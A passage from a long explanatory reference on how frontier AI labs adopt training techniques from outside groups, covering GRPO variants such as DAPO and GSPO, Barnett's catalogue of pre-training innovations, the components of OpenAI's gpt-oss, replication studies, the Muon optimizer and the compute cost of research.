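- **A higher upper limit in the clipping.** With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can gain only up to 1.2% in one round of updates, while a token at 90% can go all the way to 100%. A higher limit gives unlikely tokens more room to grow.
- **No wasted questions.** When all the answers to a question get the same reward, DAPO replaces the question with another one.
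- **Equal weight for every token.** DAPO averages over all the tokens in a group instead of averaging within each answer first, so long answers no longer get a lighter penalty per token.
- **A gentler penalty for overlong answers.** The penalty grows gradually as an answer approaches the length limit.

With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as the starting model, plain GRPO reached 30% on AIME 2024 and DAPO reached 50%. The last change, replacing questions that gave no training signal, added eight of those 20 points. The 30% baseline looks weak, since DeepSeek got 47.0% from the same starting model, though with more training steps. Details that DeepSeek left out of its paper evidently made a large difference, so a group that copied only the published formula could easily have got poor results.

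Alibaba's Qwen team proposed a more basic change in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), or GSPO. The ratio ρ corrects for the fact that a slightly older version of the model wrote the answers. GRPO computes and clips this ratio for each token, although the reward belongs to the whole answer. In a mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only some parts of the network, a small update can send a token through different parts and make its ratio jump. GSPO uses a single ratio for an answer of T tokens:

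s = (ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_T)^(1/T).

If an answer has three tokens with ratios of 1.5, 0.8 and 0.9, their product is 1.08 and s is about 1.026, so one erratic token has much less influence. The Qwen team reported that GSPO was more stable and efficient than GRPO, especially for mixture-of-experts models, and credited it with improvements in the latest Qwen3 models.

The reason for its success is less certain. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared two versions of GSPO by training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model on mathematics. One version multiplied each answer's signal by s, and the other left s out and kept only the clipping. The learning curves mostly overlapped, so most of the benefit probably comes from the clipping.

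According to *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026), GSPO gives every token in an answer the same ratio, which makes it harder to credit the tokens that mattered, and it often needs tight clipping limits that slow learning. *HISPO* (2026) proposes a compromise that treats an answer as a series of segments. GSPO's gradient, as given in that paper, still contains the factor 1/T, so GSPO doesn't remove the length bias that Liu and colleagues found. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) presents a version intended to remove it.

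### Who adopted it

GRPO spread quickly after R1 made it famous. In April 2025 Microsoft used it to train Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter model, on about 6,000 mathematics problems. NVIDIA used it for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which it built from one of Meta's Llama models, and Alibaba used it for the first Qwen3 models before developing GSPO. Mistral followed in June with Magistral, for which it removed the penalty for drifting from the frozen copy. Mistral also raised the upper clipping limit and dropped questions whose answers all got the same reward, as DAPO does.

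These developers adopted GRPO within about five months of R1, but more than a year after *DeepSeekMath*. As with multi-head latent attention, they adopted the technique more because of a successful model than because of the original paper. Huan Sun, a researcher at Ohio State University, told Nature that R1 might have inspired almost all the 2025 work on reinforcement learning for language models "one way or another". She was referring to R1's whole approach, which developers can follow without using GRPO.

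Microsoft, NVIDIA and Mistral were not leading labs in language models, and Alibaba was at most close to being one. Their reports show that GRPO was useful to developers trying to catch up, but they don't establish that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic took anything from it.

### What OpenAI had before R1

A week after R1 came out, Mark Chen, a head of research at OpenAI, congratulated DeepSeek on X and wrote that its paper showed it had "independently found some of the core ideas" that OpenAI had found on its way to o1. Chen was in a position to know, but he also had an interest in reminding people that OpenAI had been first, when R1 was making American companies look less far ahead. Public evidence also supports his claim, because OpenAI had already announced in September 2024 that it trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason step by step, and anyone could use the model.

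OpenAI had therefore already used the broad approach of giving a strong model hard problems, rewarding it for correct results and letting it write long answers. Chen did not say which ideas the two companies shared, and he did not mention GRPO. OpenAI may have trained o1 with PPO, something like RLOO, or an unpublished algorithm. It could also have used GRPO, because *DeepSeekMath* came out seven months before o1. The word "independently" refers to how DeepSeek arrived at the ideas, and doesn't rule out that OpenAI had read DeepSeek's earlier paper.

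The gpt-oss model card does not settle the question. It cites papers for rotary embeddings and FlashAttention but describes the reinforcement learning only as similar to what OpenAI used for o3, the successor to o1. Outsiders could have identified the rotary embeddings from the weights, but not the training algorithm. OpenAI therefore had more to lose by naming the algorithm, whether it had invented it or taken it from a paper.

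Other leading labs were also working on reasoning before R1, and Google had already released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. In his essay on DeepSeek, Amodei included Anthropic among the companies that had found this kind of reinforcement learning greatly improved results in mathematics and programming. He praised V3 but described R1 as essentially a replication of o1, though he was discussing R1 as a whole and did not mention GRPO.

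GRPO probably gave OpenAI little it lacked. OpenAI had invented PPO, knew how to tune it and had the compute for the critic, and the group baseline had been public since 2019. R1 may have been more useful as evidence that a lab could train a reasoning model without a critic at 671 billion parameters. Any lab still using a critic for its reasoning models in January 2025 then had a good reason to test whether it could do without one.

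## How much of a frontier model's recipe comes from outside the leading labs?

The six techniques described so far are well known partly because people regard them as outside contributions, so they can't show what share of a typical recipe comes from outside. Estimating that share requires a full list of a model's methods and where each came from. The best such list comes from Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California. He read the papers on Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier Meta and DeepSeek models they were developed from, and traced 36 pre-training innovations to the papers that introduced them. He listed 24 for Llama 3 and 17 for DeepSeek-V3, with five in common.

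### Where the 36 innovations came from

Barnett labels seven of the 36, or 19%, as academic:

- Warp specialization (2014) gives different groups of processor threads on a graphics chip different jobs. It is three years older than the Transformer.
- Byte-pair encoding (2015) builds a model's vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols. In a text full of "low" and "lower", it might merge "l" and "o" into "lo", then "lo" and "w" into "low".
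- AdamW (2017) is the usual optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. It also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, and keeps that shrinking separate from the gradient.
- RMSNorm (2019) keeps a token's vector at a steady size by dividing it by the root mean square of its numbers.
- FlashAttention (2022) speeds up attention without changing its result.
- Context parallelism (2023) splits one long text among many chips, which pass blocks of keys and values to each other.
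- Annealing on high-quality data (2024) gives the model better text near the end of training, as the learning rate falls.

The other 29 came from companies. The catalogue gives the companies' countries but not their names, so the table below groups them by where the researchers worked. Some papers had mixed teams, and another reader might group one or two entries differently.

| Source | Innovations | Share of all 36 | Share of 31, without DeepSeek's own |
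|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 7 | 19% | 23% |
| Smaller AI developers | 4 | 11% | 13% |
| Microsoft and NVIDIA | 6 | 17% | 19% |
| Meta | 6 | 17% | 19% |
| Google and DeepMind | 7 | 19% | 23% |
| OpenAI | 1 | 3% | 3% |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 14% | none |

The four entries from smaller developers are Zhuiyi's rotary embeddings, an 8-bit number format from the British chip designer Graphcore, and two ways of splitting a model's layers among chips, one from ServiceNow's researchers in Canada and one from Sea's in Singapore. ServiceNow and Sea are large companies, but neither was a major developer of language models.

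The last column leaves out DeepSeek's five entries because a developer's own inventions aren't evidence of what it took from others. The same reasoning applies to four of Meta's six entries, which Meta used in Llama. Excluding those as well, universities supplied seven of the remaining 27, or 26%. The academic share is therefore fairly stable, at about a fifth to a quarter.

The outside share is much less stable because it depends on whether Microsoft and NVIDIA are included. Universities and smaller developers account for 11 of the 31, or 35%. Adding the six from Microsoft and NVIDIA, which were not leading labs in language models either, raises the share to 55%. Most of those six are ways to train a large model on many chips at once. Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and NVIDIA was the labs' supplier, so these six are weaker examples of leading labs adopting ideas from groups without close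 ties to them.

Barnett's catalogue includes only three of the six techniques in this reference, and only FlashAttention counts as academic. Rotary embeddings came from a company, and DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention itself. The catalogue omits LoRA, direct preference optimization and GRPO because Barnett left out everything after pre-training.

He also cautions that developers tend to cite their own work, which inflates the number of Chinese innovations in particular, and that the catalogue covers no closed models. If OpenAI or Google adds many private methods to the public ones, the outside share of its recipe is lower than Llama 3's, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

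A simple count also gives every entry equal weight. The Transformer is one entry, and so is DeepSeek's later check that an OpenAI training method worked for DeepSeek's own models. Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead, appears twice, once for Meta's version and once for DeepSeek's. Some entries were only the stated inspiration for what Meta or DeepSeek built.

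### An older count that leaves universities out

A 2023 study by Cottier and colleagues includes a published list of 26 innovations. Across the ten largest documented language models of the time, there were 55 adoptions of Google's 14 innovations, 19 of OpenAI's five, and 13 of Meta's three. The average innovation from each company therefore appeared in about four of the ten models, and Google led because it had published more innovations.

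These figures can't be used to measure the academic share. Cottier and colleagues were comparing companies, so their headline figures exclude any innovation that came only from universities, such as Adam, the optimizer that AdamW modified. Their full dataset includes these innovations.

The study excluded GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for lack of information, so none of its ten models came from OpenAI. Other companies therefore made all 19 adoptions of OpenAI's innovations, and the study contains no evidence about what OpenAI adopted from others.

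The totals also depend on how finely inventions are divided. Google's 2017 Transformer paper accounts for three of the 26 entries: the general design, its encoder-decoder form and the sinusoidal position embeddings. Meta would rank ahead of OpenAI if just one OpenAI entry, the practice of putting examples in a prompt, were dropped. Cottier and colleagues called some of these choices "somewhat arbitrary" and asked readers to treat this part of their results with particular caution.

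### The parts of gpt-oss

The gpt-oss model card comes closest to listing the components of a recent OpenAI model. OpenAI cites papers for most of the components but doesn't say who invented them. The table shows who first published each one, excluding general software.

| Component | First published by | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | University of Edinburgh | 2015 |
| Transformer | Google | 2017 |
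| Sparse mixture of experts | Google | 2017 |
| Normalization before each block | Facebook | 2018 |
| RMSNorm | University of Edinburgh | 2019 |
| Alternating full and local attention | OpenAI | 2019 |
| SwiGLU, a gated activation function | Google | 2020 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Zhuiyi Technology | 2021 |
| FlashAttention | Stanford and Buffalo | 2022 |
| Grouped-query attention | Google | 2023 |
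| Learned term in the softmax's denominator | Evan Miller, on his own website (a similar idea) | 2023 |
| YaRN | Nous Research, EleutherAI and the University of Geneva | 2023 |
| MXFP4, a number format of about 4 bits | Open Compute Project, an industry consortium | 2023 |
| Instruction hierarchy | OpenAI | 2024 |
| Deliberative alignment | OpenAI | 2024 |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | The card doesn't name the algorithm | |

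The last three rows concern how OpenAI trained the finished model to reason and behave. Of the 13 components above them, six came from universities, a start-up, a volunteer collective, a small company or an individual. Four came from Google, and one each from Facebook, OpenAI and the consortium. Seven of the 13 are also in Barnett's catalogue, so OpenAI and Meta evidently relied on many of the same public methods.

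In several of these rows, the "first published" entry is a judgement. The basic idea of a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each input to a few specialised sub-networks, goes back to academic work from 1991. For normalization before each block, the card cites GPT-2 and a 2020 paper, while Cottier and colleagues traced it to two Facebook researchers.

Outside groups can be wrongly credited with techniques that a leading lab published first. In *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss*, Raschka credited local attention to a 2020 paper called Longformer, then was surprised to find that GPT-3 had already used a form of it. OpenAI had published its own version in 2019. If a specialist who reads model code closely can make this mistake about published work, mistakes about unpublished methods must be easy to make.

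OpenAI gained Triton, the language used for the models' kernels, by hiring its inventor. Tillet first published it in 2019 with two colleagues while he was at Harvard, and he continued developing it at OpenAI. A list of citations would not distinguish this from a case where the company had only read his paper.

### Did OpenAI use public parts to protect private ones?

An open model's components reveal little about a company's best models if the company chose those components because they were already public. According to Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel claimed on X before the release that OpenAI had trained its open models with only publicly known components, so that it could release something useful without revealing what was in models such as GPT-4o. Aleksa Gordic, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told Goldman that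 Meta and Mistral had likewise kept proprietary information out of their open-weight models.

The article doesn't quote anyone at OpenAI confirming this, and its main example is wrong. OpenAI describes a standard linear router that scores the experts and picks four, out of 128 in the larger model and 32 in the smaller. Goldman wrote that the models use 12 of 64 experts and that the model card doesn't describe how the experts are chosen.

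Even so, Patel's claim is plausible and fits the architecture, in which Raschka found "nothing novel or unusual at first glance". If Patel is right, the table still shows which public methods OpenAI considered worth using, and nearly half of them came from outsiders.

The quality of gpt-oss suggests that private architecture may not have added much at this level. On several reasoning tests, the larger gpt-oss model came close to o4-mini, a closed model OpenAI had released four months earlier. Interconnects' launch-day commentary, *gpt-oss*, called it a "huge proof of concept" for standard community architectures.

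However, OpenAI also used private methods in the later stages. It reports in *Introducing gpt-oss* that it used the same post-training techniques as for its best proprietary reasoning models, and these can't be determined from the weights. OpenAI also hasn't published o4-mini's size, so a better private architecture could have let that model reach the same scores with less computation. The comparison is therefore consistent with OpenAI's main secrets being in data and training, but doesn't prove that they are. Raschka also suspects that most gains come from data and small changes to algorithms, and that staff moving between labs keep their architectures similar, though he calls this "pure speculation".

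The public evidence doesn't show that OpenAI copied the details of DeepSeek's architecture for gpt-oss, though it may have noticed DeepSeek's success with sparse models. Interconnects described recent open models as very sparse mixtures of experts "inspired by the DeepSeek architecture". The larger gpt-oss model uses about 4.4% of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek-V3 uses about 5.5%. But DeepSeek favours many small experts plus a shared one that processes every token, while gpt-oss has no shared expert, and Raschka found the experts in the smaller gpt-oss model surprisingly few and large. The gpt-oss model card cites Google's papers for the design.

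### Most published improvements fail in later tests

These lists contain only methods that somebody adopted. How much a leading lab gains from reading outside research also depends on how often a published improvement works when someone else tries it.

At Google, Narang, Chung and colleagues reimplemented more than 40 proposed changes to the Transformer in one codebase for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They compared each change with the same baseline, a 223-million-parameter model pre-trained on about 34 billion tokens. Most of the changes made no meaningful difference.

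The changes that helped fell into three groups: small changes, such as a new activation function or type of normalization; changes that added parameters or made the model slower; and changes from people who had worked in the same Google codebase. SwiGLU, RMSNorm and mixtures of experts all helped, and gpt-oss uses all three. RMSNorm came from a university, so at least one outside technique helped in a leading lab's tests.

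The third group makes the result harder to interpret. A method may do well in its inventors' code because they tuned everything else around it, and a test in Google's code could give Google's methods the same advantage. Noam Shazeer, who invented SwiGLU and helped invent the sparse mixture of experts, was on the team. To guard against errors, Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the team's code. Six replied, and all said it was correct.

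Correct code can still be run with unsuitable settings, though. The researchers kept the settings fixed because they wanted to find changes that help without special tuning. A lab that tests outside methods this way saves a lot of effort but will sometimes reject a good one, just as an engineer could reject LoRA after training it at the learning rate used for full fine-tuning.

### A stricter test in 2026

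Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 mostly newer changes. For each change, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on about 23 billion tokens and measured its average accuracy on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They also trained the baseline three times to see how much its score varied by chance. The baseline averaged 48.3%, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points.

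Six changes appeared to help, seven made no clear difference and six did harm. With 19 comparisons, some would appear to help by chance, and only two improvements remained after a correction for this. Training with one of them, HybridNorm, then broke down in all three attempts at three billion parameters. The only remaining improvement was Softpick, which replaces the softmax with a function that gives many tokens a weight of exactly zero. It raised average accuracy by 0.9 points.

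Even this success is less certain than it looks, because the correction relied on a standard deviation from only three runs, which is very imprecise. Zhao and colleagues also ran a t-test that allows for the small number of runs and got a p-value of 0.0053 for Softpick. That is above 0.0026, the usual 5% threshold divided by 19 comparisons, so Softpick would not have passed on that test alone.

A quick test that measures only the loss on held-out text can make a harmful change look nearly harmless. Sigmoid attention, which scores each earlier token independently instead of making the weights add up to one, raised that loss by only 2.4% but lowered accuracy by 16 points.

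The success rate of one or two in 19 is not an estimate for all published research, because Zhao and colleagues chose the methods to cover several parts of the model and didn't tune the settings for each. Their baseline also included rotary embeddings, SwiGLU and grouped-query attention, which makes further improvement harder. The failures weren't confined to small groups. Sigmoid attention came from Apple, and another of the worst performers came from the developer of Kimi K2.

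At such rates, a researcher at a leading lab who reads 40 papers may find only a few methods that help. Without good outside evidence, the researcher has to use computing time to test all 40.

### Muon, an optimizer that did spread

Researchers have often claimed that a new optimizer trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared ten carefully tuned optimizers and found that the best were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Much of the advantage reported earlier had come from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW.

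Muon was among the best. Keller Jordan and six colleagues published it in 2024 as a blog post. AdamW adjusts the step for each number in a weight matrix separately, while Muon treats the matrix as a whole. It keeps a running sum M of recent gradients G, and factors M into directions and strengths:

M ← μM + G

M = USVᵀ

W ← W − ηUVᵀ.

Here μ sets how quickly old gradients fade, and η is the learning rate. U and V contain directions, and the diagonal matrix S gives M's strength in each. Muon drops S, so every direction gets a step of the same size. An exact factorization would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, which graphics chips do quickly.

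Suppose M is a two-by-two matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It has strength 3 in the direction where both inputs rise together and strength 1 in the direction where one rises and the other falls. Leaving out weight decay, AdamW's first step depends only on the sign of each entry, so all four entries change equally and the step acts only on the first direction. For Muon, UVᵀ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which acts equally on both directions. A model trained with Muon can therefore keep learning from weaker patterns in the gradients when a few strong ones would otherwise dominate.

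In 2025, Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, using a modified version of Muon. Zhipu used Muon for GLM-5, but had to adapt it before it worked well with latent attention. Both models are far larger than those in the 2025 comparison, so Muon remained practical at that size. But we can't tell from either company's use of Muon how much faster it was than a well-tuned AdamW would have been.

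Jordan later joined OpenAI, giving it someone who knew Muon thoroughly. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it trains its main models with Muon, and the gpt-oss model card doesn't list an optimizer.

### How much are the adopted methods worth?

Counting methods does not measure their value. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tried to estimate how much each innovation contributed to progress in pre-training. Its researchers removed or replaced individual methods in small models and measured how much more computation the models then needed. Most of the innovations they tested gave small gains that were about the same at every scale. Together, these gains came to less than a factor of ten, or roughly 10% of the total improvement at 2023 levels of computation.

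Most of the rest came from methods whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. The largest was the change from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer, which Google invented in 2017. A ranking by value would therefore put the Transformer far ahead of any of the seven academic entries in Barnett's catalogue. By this measure, a leading lab supplied the most important part of the recipe, and outsiders mostly contributed smaller improvements.

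However, this measure largely misses two of the best outside techniques. It counts arithmetic, so it would entirely leave out FlashAttention, which saves time but not arithmetic. Multi-head latent attention mainly reduces the cost of serving a finished model, which a study of pre-training doesn't cover.

Small gains can still be useful. Barnett cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient provides about one month of average progress, and one that makes it 1.3 times as efficient provides about three months. Five independent methods that each provide a 1.1-times gain would together make training about 1.6 times as efficient, which is about five months of progress. These conversions are rough because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found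 that the measured rate of progress depends on the scale and on the older method chosen for comparison.

The same study concluded that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of computing power more than those with little. A published method whose benefit grows with scale could therefore help a leading lab more than the group that invented it. But if Muon's advantage kept shrinking beyond 1.2 billion parameters, the university groups that train small models would gain the most from it, and a leading lab might gain too little to justify switching.

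## How can groups with far less compute find techniques that the leaders use?

The experiments behind a useful method often need little compute. For each of the 36 pre-training innovations in his catalogue, Barnett estimated how many arithmetic operations the experiments in the original paper took. The table converts some of his estimates into time on one NVIDIA H100 chip, assuming it runs at 40% of its top speed.

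| Innovation | First published by | Operations | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1 day |
| Rotary position embeddings | Zhuiyi Technology | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 3 days |
| FlashAttention | Stanford and Buffalo | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 18 days |
| Grouped-query attention | Google | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 8 weeks |
| Multi-head latent attention | DeepSeek | 1.6 × 10²³ | 12 years |
| Multi-token prediction | Meta | 3.9 × 10²³ | 31 years |

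Most university groups could run the experiments for the first three techniques. The experiments for latent attention took about 250 times as much computation as those for FlashAttention, and would occupy a server with eight H100s for about 19 months.

Nine of the 36 innovations needed negligible compute. In Barnett's analysis, a legal cap equal to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would have ruled out only about half of the 36, and so would a cap of eight H100s. Six of the seven academic innovations took less than 10²¹ operations. The exception, annealing on high-quality data, took about 10²³ and came from a project with dozens of authors.

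These estimates leave out failed experiments and later tests by other people. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, EleutherAI's six comparison runs for rotary embeddings took about 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations, nearly three times as many as the original paper's experiments. Both sets of experiments together would still take one H100 about 11 days. Barnett's figures can also overstate the compute an invention requires, because researchers tend to use the chips they have.

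### Are universities being priced out?

Among innovations that needed more than negligible computation, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Computing power per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so the dollar cost roughly doubled annually. Barnett calculated that if these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s. At 40% of top speed, those chips would need about a month. If each rents for $2 an hour, the experiments for one paper would cost about $1.4 million, more than most university groups could pay.

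But new ideas probably require less computation than the trend suggests. Of the eight innovations dated 2024, five came from DeepSeek and two from Meta, the developers whose models Barnett studied. Both companies had large clusters and good reason to test a method thoroughly before building it into their next model. Their spending is therefore weak evidence of the minimum a university would need to discover the same method and produce encouraging results.

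Barnett's figures also cover only pre-training. He noted that later stages of training have generally used much less compute, so inventing methods for them, such as DPO and GRPO, may require less compute too. This advantage may shrink as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning.

### Which ideas are cheap to check?

Exact speed-ups, such as FlashAttention, are the easiest to check because testing them takes a few passes through a model instead of a full training run. Barnett marked 13 of the 36 innovations as mathematically equivalent to what they replaced.

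Developing some exact speed-ups still requires a large cluster for a short time. The experiments for one NVIDIA-led method of splitting a model among many chips needed almost no computation in total, but they ran on hardware as powerful as about 480 H100s. FlashAttention speeds up work inside a single chip, and its main training tests ran on eight A100s. A university is therefore much better placed to find speed-ups for a single chip than new ways to coordinate thousands of chips.

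Derivations also take little compute. Rotary embeddings and DPO both came from algebra, as did the discovery of GRPO's length bias. Researchers still need experiments to show that a method trains well, but they can use algebra to choose which of many possible changes to test.

Other methods need training runs, but their benefits appear even in small models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most of the individual changes it tested, including newer position embeddings, reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. It also compared a modern Transformer with one that lacked four later improvements, at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The modern version was better at every size, and its advantage hardly changed as the models grew. A student with one chip could find such a method, and a leading lab could still benefit from it.

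Ideas about training data can also have effects large enough to detect without a big cluster. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) describes an early experiment on delta learning, an idea later used in Olmo 3. A model that solved 76.0% of a set of mathematics problems fell to 46.4% after fine-tuning on answers from weaker models. Training with DPO on pairs of weak answers instead raised its score to 81.5%.

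However, results from small models can be misleading. Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as models grew, and some useful techniques help little until the training run is large.

Groups with little compute can miss techniques whose advantage appears only at large scale. The clearest example is how to divide computation between a larger model and more training text. OpenAI researchers published a rule for this in 2020, and DeepMind researchers published a better one, known as Chinchilla scaling, in 2022, after experiments that took about 10²³ operations. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that the two rules performed similarly at the sizes OpenAI had tested, but that the newer one did better at larger sizes. At 2023 levels of computation, switching to it improved efficiency by an estimated factor of 3.7. A university group working only with small models would have had little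 reason to switch.

The Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM networks also grew with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach a fairly easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 levels gave a factor of several hundred, but this is a large extrapolation from small models and is sensitive to the estimated growth rates.

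Inventing the Transformer did not take much compute. The original experiments used less than half as many operations as those for rotary embeddings, and the Transformer's eightfold advantage was already visible in small models. A university could have supplied enough compute to invent it. Large training runs mattered more for finding out how valuable it was.

### Does scarcity make researchers more inventive?

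Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that a tenfold shortage of compute pushes smaller labs to try risky ideas that could save a lot of computation. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The essay credits DeepSeek's latent attention and GRPO to good research judgement. A leading lab has more reason to keep to proven methods, because its training runs are many times larger and a failed one costs many times more.

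There are also strong reasons to expect more discoveries from richer labs, which can run more experiments, test whether ideas still work at scale, and pay more for talent. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. It also notes that OpenAI and Google developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. It concludes that labs with less compute are unlikely to innovate much faster than the leaders and may well be slower.

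Past breakthroughs are weaker evidence than they seem that finding new techniques takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI concedes in a footnote that these advances may not have needed much, but replies that rich labs did make them. The Transformer experiments used little compute, which supports the footnote's concession. Google may have discovered the Transformer because it had unusually good researchers, in which case its compute helped mainly by attracting them.

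The techniques in the earlier sections give some support to the idea that scarcity helps. LoRA and GRPO both made training possible with fewer chips, and DPO helped groups that couldn't get PPO to work. But rotary embeddings did not arise from an obvious shortage, and LoRA came from one of the world's richest companies. These techniques also all succeeded, so they can't show how often scarcity led researchers to waste time on bad ideas.

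The number of outside groups probably matters more than any creativity that comes from having few chips. If a test takes a few chip-days, hundreds of groups can each try a different idea, and a leading lab can wait to see which ideas work. The lab may then benefit more than the inventor, because a 10% saving is worth far more on an enormous computing bill.

A group can contribute one good method and remain far behind, so Epoch AI's pessimism about smaller labs catching up is compatible with a steady supply of useful outside techniques. Epoch AI notes that rich labs can copy poorer labs just as poorer labs copy rich ones, especially when the poorer labs publish their models.

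Outside groups need something recent to improve. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that frontier companies may keep innovations secret, or develop methods that suit only their own models, hardware and software. Academics would then be improving older public methods, and some of their gains might duplicate or conflict with what a leading lab already does. Open-weight models reduce this problem by giving outsiders a fairly modern starting point.

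### How a method gets inside a company

Releasing code is the fastest way to get a technique adopted, because a company's engineers can run it on their own model before deciding whether the paper is right. Microsoft released a LoRA library, for example, and EleutherAI added rotary embeddings to four codebases.

Shared libraries let a company adopt a method without anyone there studying it. Barnett's catalogue includes several techniques that spread with training software, among them Microsoft's ZeRO, which removes duplicate copies of the data structures used in training across chips. Both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used it. FlashAttention reached many developers through PyTorch. Chip makers can also spread a published idea by building it into their own kernels. A lab that calls the attention program in NVIDIA's cuDNN library may be benefiting from outside research that its engineers have never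 read.

Companies also hire the inventors. Stanford IRIS Lab's *Lab Members* page lists two of DPO's six inventors at leading labs, Eric Mitchell at OpenAI and Archit Sharma at Google DeepMind. A third, Rafael Rafailov, went to Thinking Machines.

Mitchell and Sharma moved after DPO was public. Mitchell was still at Stanford several months after the paper came out, though the exact date of his move is unclear. The notice for his talk at MIT, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes him as a final-year Stanford student and mentions the Zephyr and Tülu models trained with DPO. Sharma, who had previously worked at Google Brain, joined Google DeepMind in September 2024, 16 months after the paper. That date comes from *Archit S*, a profile on the recruiting site Stackforce, which is not a very strong source.

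Google already knew about DPO when it hired Sharma. Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind had by then published their comparison of online and offline training. But an inventor can add knowledge that rarely gets into a paper, such as which settings fail and which promising early ideas didn't work.

Edward Hu, the first author of the LoRA paper, also went to OpenAI. His GitHub profile lists him as a researcher there but gives no starting date, and the Deep Tech Week page *Edward Hu* describes him as the founder of a start-up, so he may have left. Weizhu Chen, another of LoRA's inventors, works on OpenAI's models while employed at Microsoft, where he leads a team that trains both companies' models, according to the Microsoft page *Weizhu Chen*.

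These few moves don't show how often labs acquire techniques by hiring, but researchers with influential early work do seem especially likely to leave universities. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026) describes a model that Jurowetzki and colleagues built from data on nearly seven million papers. In that model, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citation counts. A lab that hires such researchers also gains their later ideas, which will no longer count as outside techniques.

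### Why adoption takes more than reading the paper

A company needs researchers of its own to make good use of other people's research. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defines its title term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially, and argues that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. Research spending therefore produces new ideas and also makes the firm better at using ideas from elsewhere.

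An engineer who has spent a year tuning PPO can quickly see which parts of it DPO removes and what might go wrong without them. Someone who has never trained a model on human preferences could follow the algebra without knowing whether the method was worth a month's work. Staff at a leading lab can also draw on their own failed experiments to understand why an outside group's version succeeded.

Cohen and Levinthal expected a firm's own research to matter most when outside knowledge is complex or poorly suited to the firm's needs. The firm's research makes no difference if anyone can use an idea without special expertise, which is nearly true of FlashAttention in PyTorch. Latent attention is much harder to adopt. Zhipu had to change its optimizer before the method came close to matching grouped-query attention, and a company without experienced researchers might have given up after the first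 result.

Hiring can only partly replace this experience. Cohen and Levinthal argued that much of the knowledge a new employee needs is specific to the firm, and they cited evidence that new technical staff took a long time to become fully effective. An inventor of DPO who joined a leading lab would already know the loss function, but would have to learn how the lab collects preferences and which of its tests predict whether users will like a model.

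One well-informed employee may not be enough, because a firm's absorptive capacity also depends on whether its teams share enough background to understand one another. But a group that shares too much background may communicate well internally and dismiss ideas from outside. In an extreme case, which Cohen and Levinthal called "lockout," a firm stops investing in a fast-moving field, fails to notice later progress, and so never sees a reason to invest again.

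Poor communication between teams may partly explain Google's apparent neglect of LoRA, but lockout is unlikely, since Google had invented the similar adapter layers.

Incomplete public evidence causes some delays. Lambert recalls that open-source developers took months to find good settings for DPO. A leading lab might have been quicker, but it would still have had to run the experiments. A well-prepared lab can sometimes move very fast. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning models within about two weeks of the o1 announcement. If the rumour is true, Anthropic's own earlier work on reinforcement learning probably helped.

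The delay before adoption also depends on the type of method. A lab can switch to FlashAttention during a training run, and it can try DPO on a model it has already pre-trained. To use a new position embedding or form of attention, it usually has to wait for the next large pre-training run, which may take several months.

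## Do these cases show that leading labs lack, or already hold, most useful ideas?

A paper can speed up a leading lab only if the lab lacks the idea or lacks good evidence that it works. People who follow the industry disagree about how often that is the case. Some believe the leading labs already have most useful ideas, so papers rarely teach them anything. Others believe the labs know little that isn't public and owe their lead to compute, data and execution.

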